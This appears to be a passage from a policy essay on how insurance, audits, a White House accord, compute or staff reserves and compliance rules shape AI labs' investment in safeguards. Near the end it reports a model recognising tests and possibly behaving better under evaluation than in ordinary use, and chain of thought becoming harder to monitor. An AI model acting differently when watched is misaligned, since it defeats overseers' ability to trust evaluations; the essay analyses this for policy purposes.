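Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a regular bill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab must carry $10 billion of cover and its insurer puts the yearly chance of a total loss at 2%. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $200 million a year. If a second sandbox lowers the chance to 1.5%, the premium falls to $150 million. The manager who paid for the sandbox can then point to a saving of $50 million every year, instead of to an accident that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

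But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful once someone else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it more than offset this effect. An insurer can inspect the company, charge more for poor safeguards, leave part of each loss to the company, refuse cover, or fund safety research. In other industries, some insurers have done such things, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

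Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because market forces already discourage many accidents that hurt customers and companies tend to underestimate rare disasters. He favours requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a lab use an insurer it owned alone. If one lab's disaster raised every co-owner's costs, each would have a reason to demand better safeguards from the others.

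A joint insurer would also see several labs' records, which would help it set prices, but nobody has the long accident record that lets a car insurer estimate losses. If the insurer misjudges a safeguard's value, the discount will draw engineers to the wrong work. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from wider insurance, although it didn't fund the research. He thinks the arrangement he favours is unlikely to appear unless governments require it.

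### Audits and the White House accord

Audits make fines and lawsuits more effective by raising the chance that someone finds a missing safeguard. In the example of the fine, if the chance that a lab with weak monitoring receives the maximum fine rose from 5% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from $60 million to $600 million. An Illinois audit wouldn't by itself lead to an EU fine, but an insurer, customer or court could use its findings if they were available.

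How much an audit adds also depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether a lab follows its own policy, a lab with a vague policy could pass with weak sandboxes. If the auditor tries to break out of a sandbox, the lab has more reason to assign an engineer to strengthen it. Labs may start this work before audits begin in 2028, since they will need time to fix what an auditor would find, but those audits will give little protection to models released in 2026.

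The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It adds no expected fine, so any commercial return has to come from reputation or from avoiding stricter laws later. The accord could do more by giving the board committee authority. If the committee hears directly from safety staff, it can object to a launch even when product managers don't want to wait, provided that its members have the time and knowledge to ask informed questions.

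### Reserving staff or computing power

A lab could also set aside a fixed share of its engineers or GPUs for safeguards. The manager of those engineers would then compare a monitor only with other safeguards, not with a new product feature. In the ten-engineer example, reserving 40% of staff would produce the best result overall. Nobody knows the right share at a real lab, though, and it changes as models become more capable.

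The share of computing reserved for safety needs a clear definition, or the lab can meet it by relabelling existing work. Someone would have to decide whether instruction-following counts, since it also improves the product, and whether monitoring does. If monitoring takes 20% extra computing, as OpenAI estimates, it makes up a sixth of the total. A lab that monitored everything could then meet a 10% reserve without doing any safety research. Separate shares for monitoring and research would prevent this.

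A computing reserve also needs to grow with the company and have a shorter deadline than the four years in OpenAI's Superalignment pledge. The company could base the reserve on its current computing each month or quarter and carry forward any unused part.

An outside auditor could check a computing reserve fairly easily, because a lab's software already records which jobs run on which machines. The auditor would need those records, the company's total computing use, and permission to inspect a sample of jobs to see whether they are labeled correctly. Staff time is harder to check, because an engineer may work on a product and its access controls in the same afternoon, and a lab could assign its least experienced people to the reserve. The auditor would have to interview staff and look at who did the work, which takes longer.

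### What compliance can take away from safeguards

Rules meant to move engineers to safeguards can end up occupying them with compliance work. Suppose three authorities each ask a lab to document and test its monitor, and each request takes six engineer-weeks from the team that maintains it. The total is 18 engineer-weeks, not much less than the 22 the lab would need to install and run a monitor bought from outside. If all three authorities accepted the same report, the team could use 12 of those weeks to improve the monitor.

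Some of this work is useful in itself. Writing down why an engineer chose a setting helps newcomers, and preparing for an audit may reveal a forgotten account with access to a model's weights. Lawyers and compliance specialists can also do part of it without taking engineers' time. But they can't explain how a classifier behaves when a server fails, so a rule that requires frequent reports on such details will keep interrupting the few engineers who can.

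A rule can also make a lab favour safeguards that are easy to demonstrate, as in the cases Shlegeris describes, where companies adopt measures to satisfy outsiders. If a regulator had asked only for the share of jailbreaks refused, GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% would have looked like a clear improvement. But that figure doesn't measure whether monitors can still rely on the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI found had become harder to monitor.

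Test results may also become less informative over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Regulators can reduce the problem by changing the tests without notice, checking records of ordinary use, and having people attack the safeguards. Those methods take more skilled time than counting refusals, and the labs are often trying to hire the same people who can do them.
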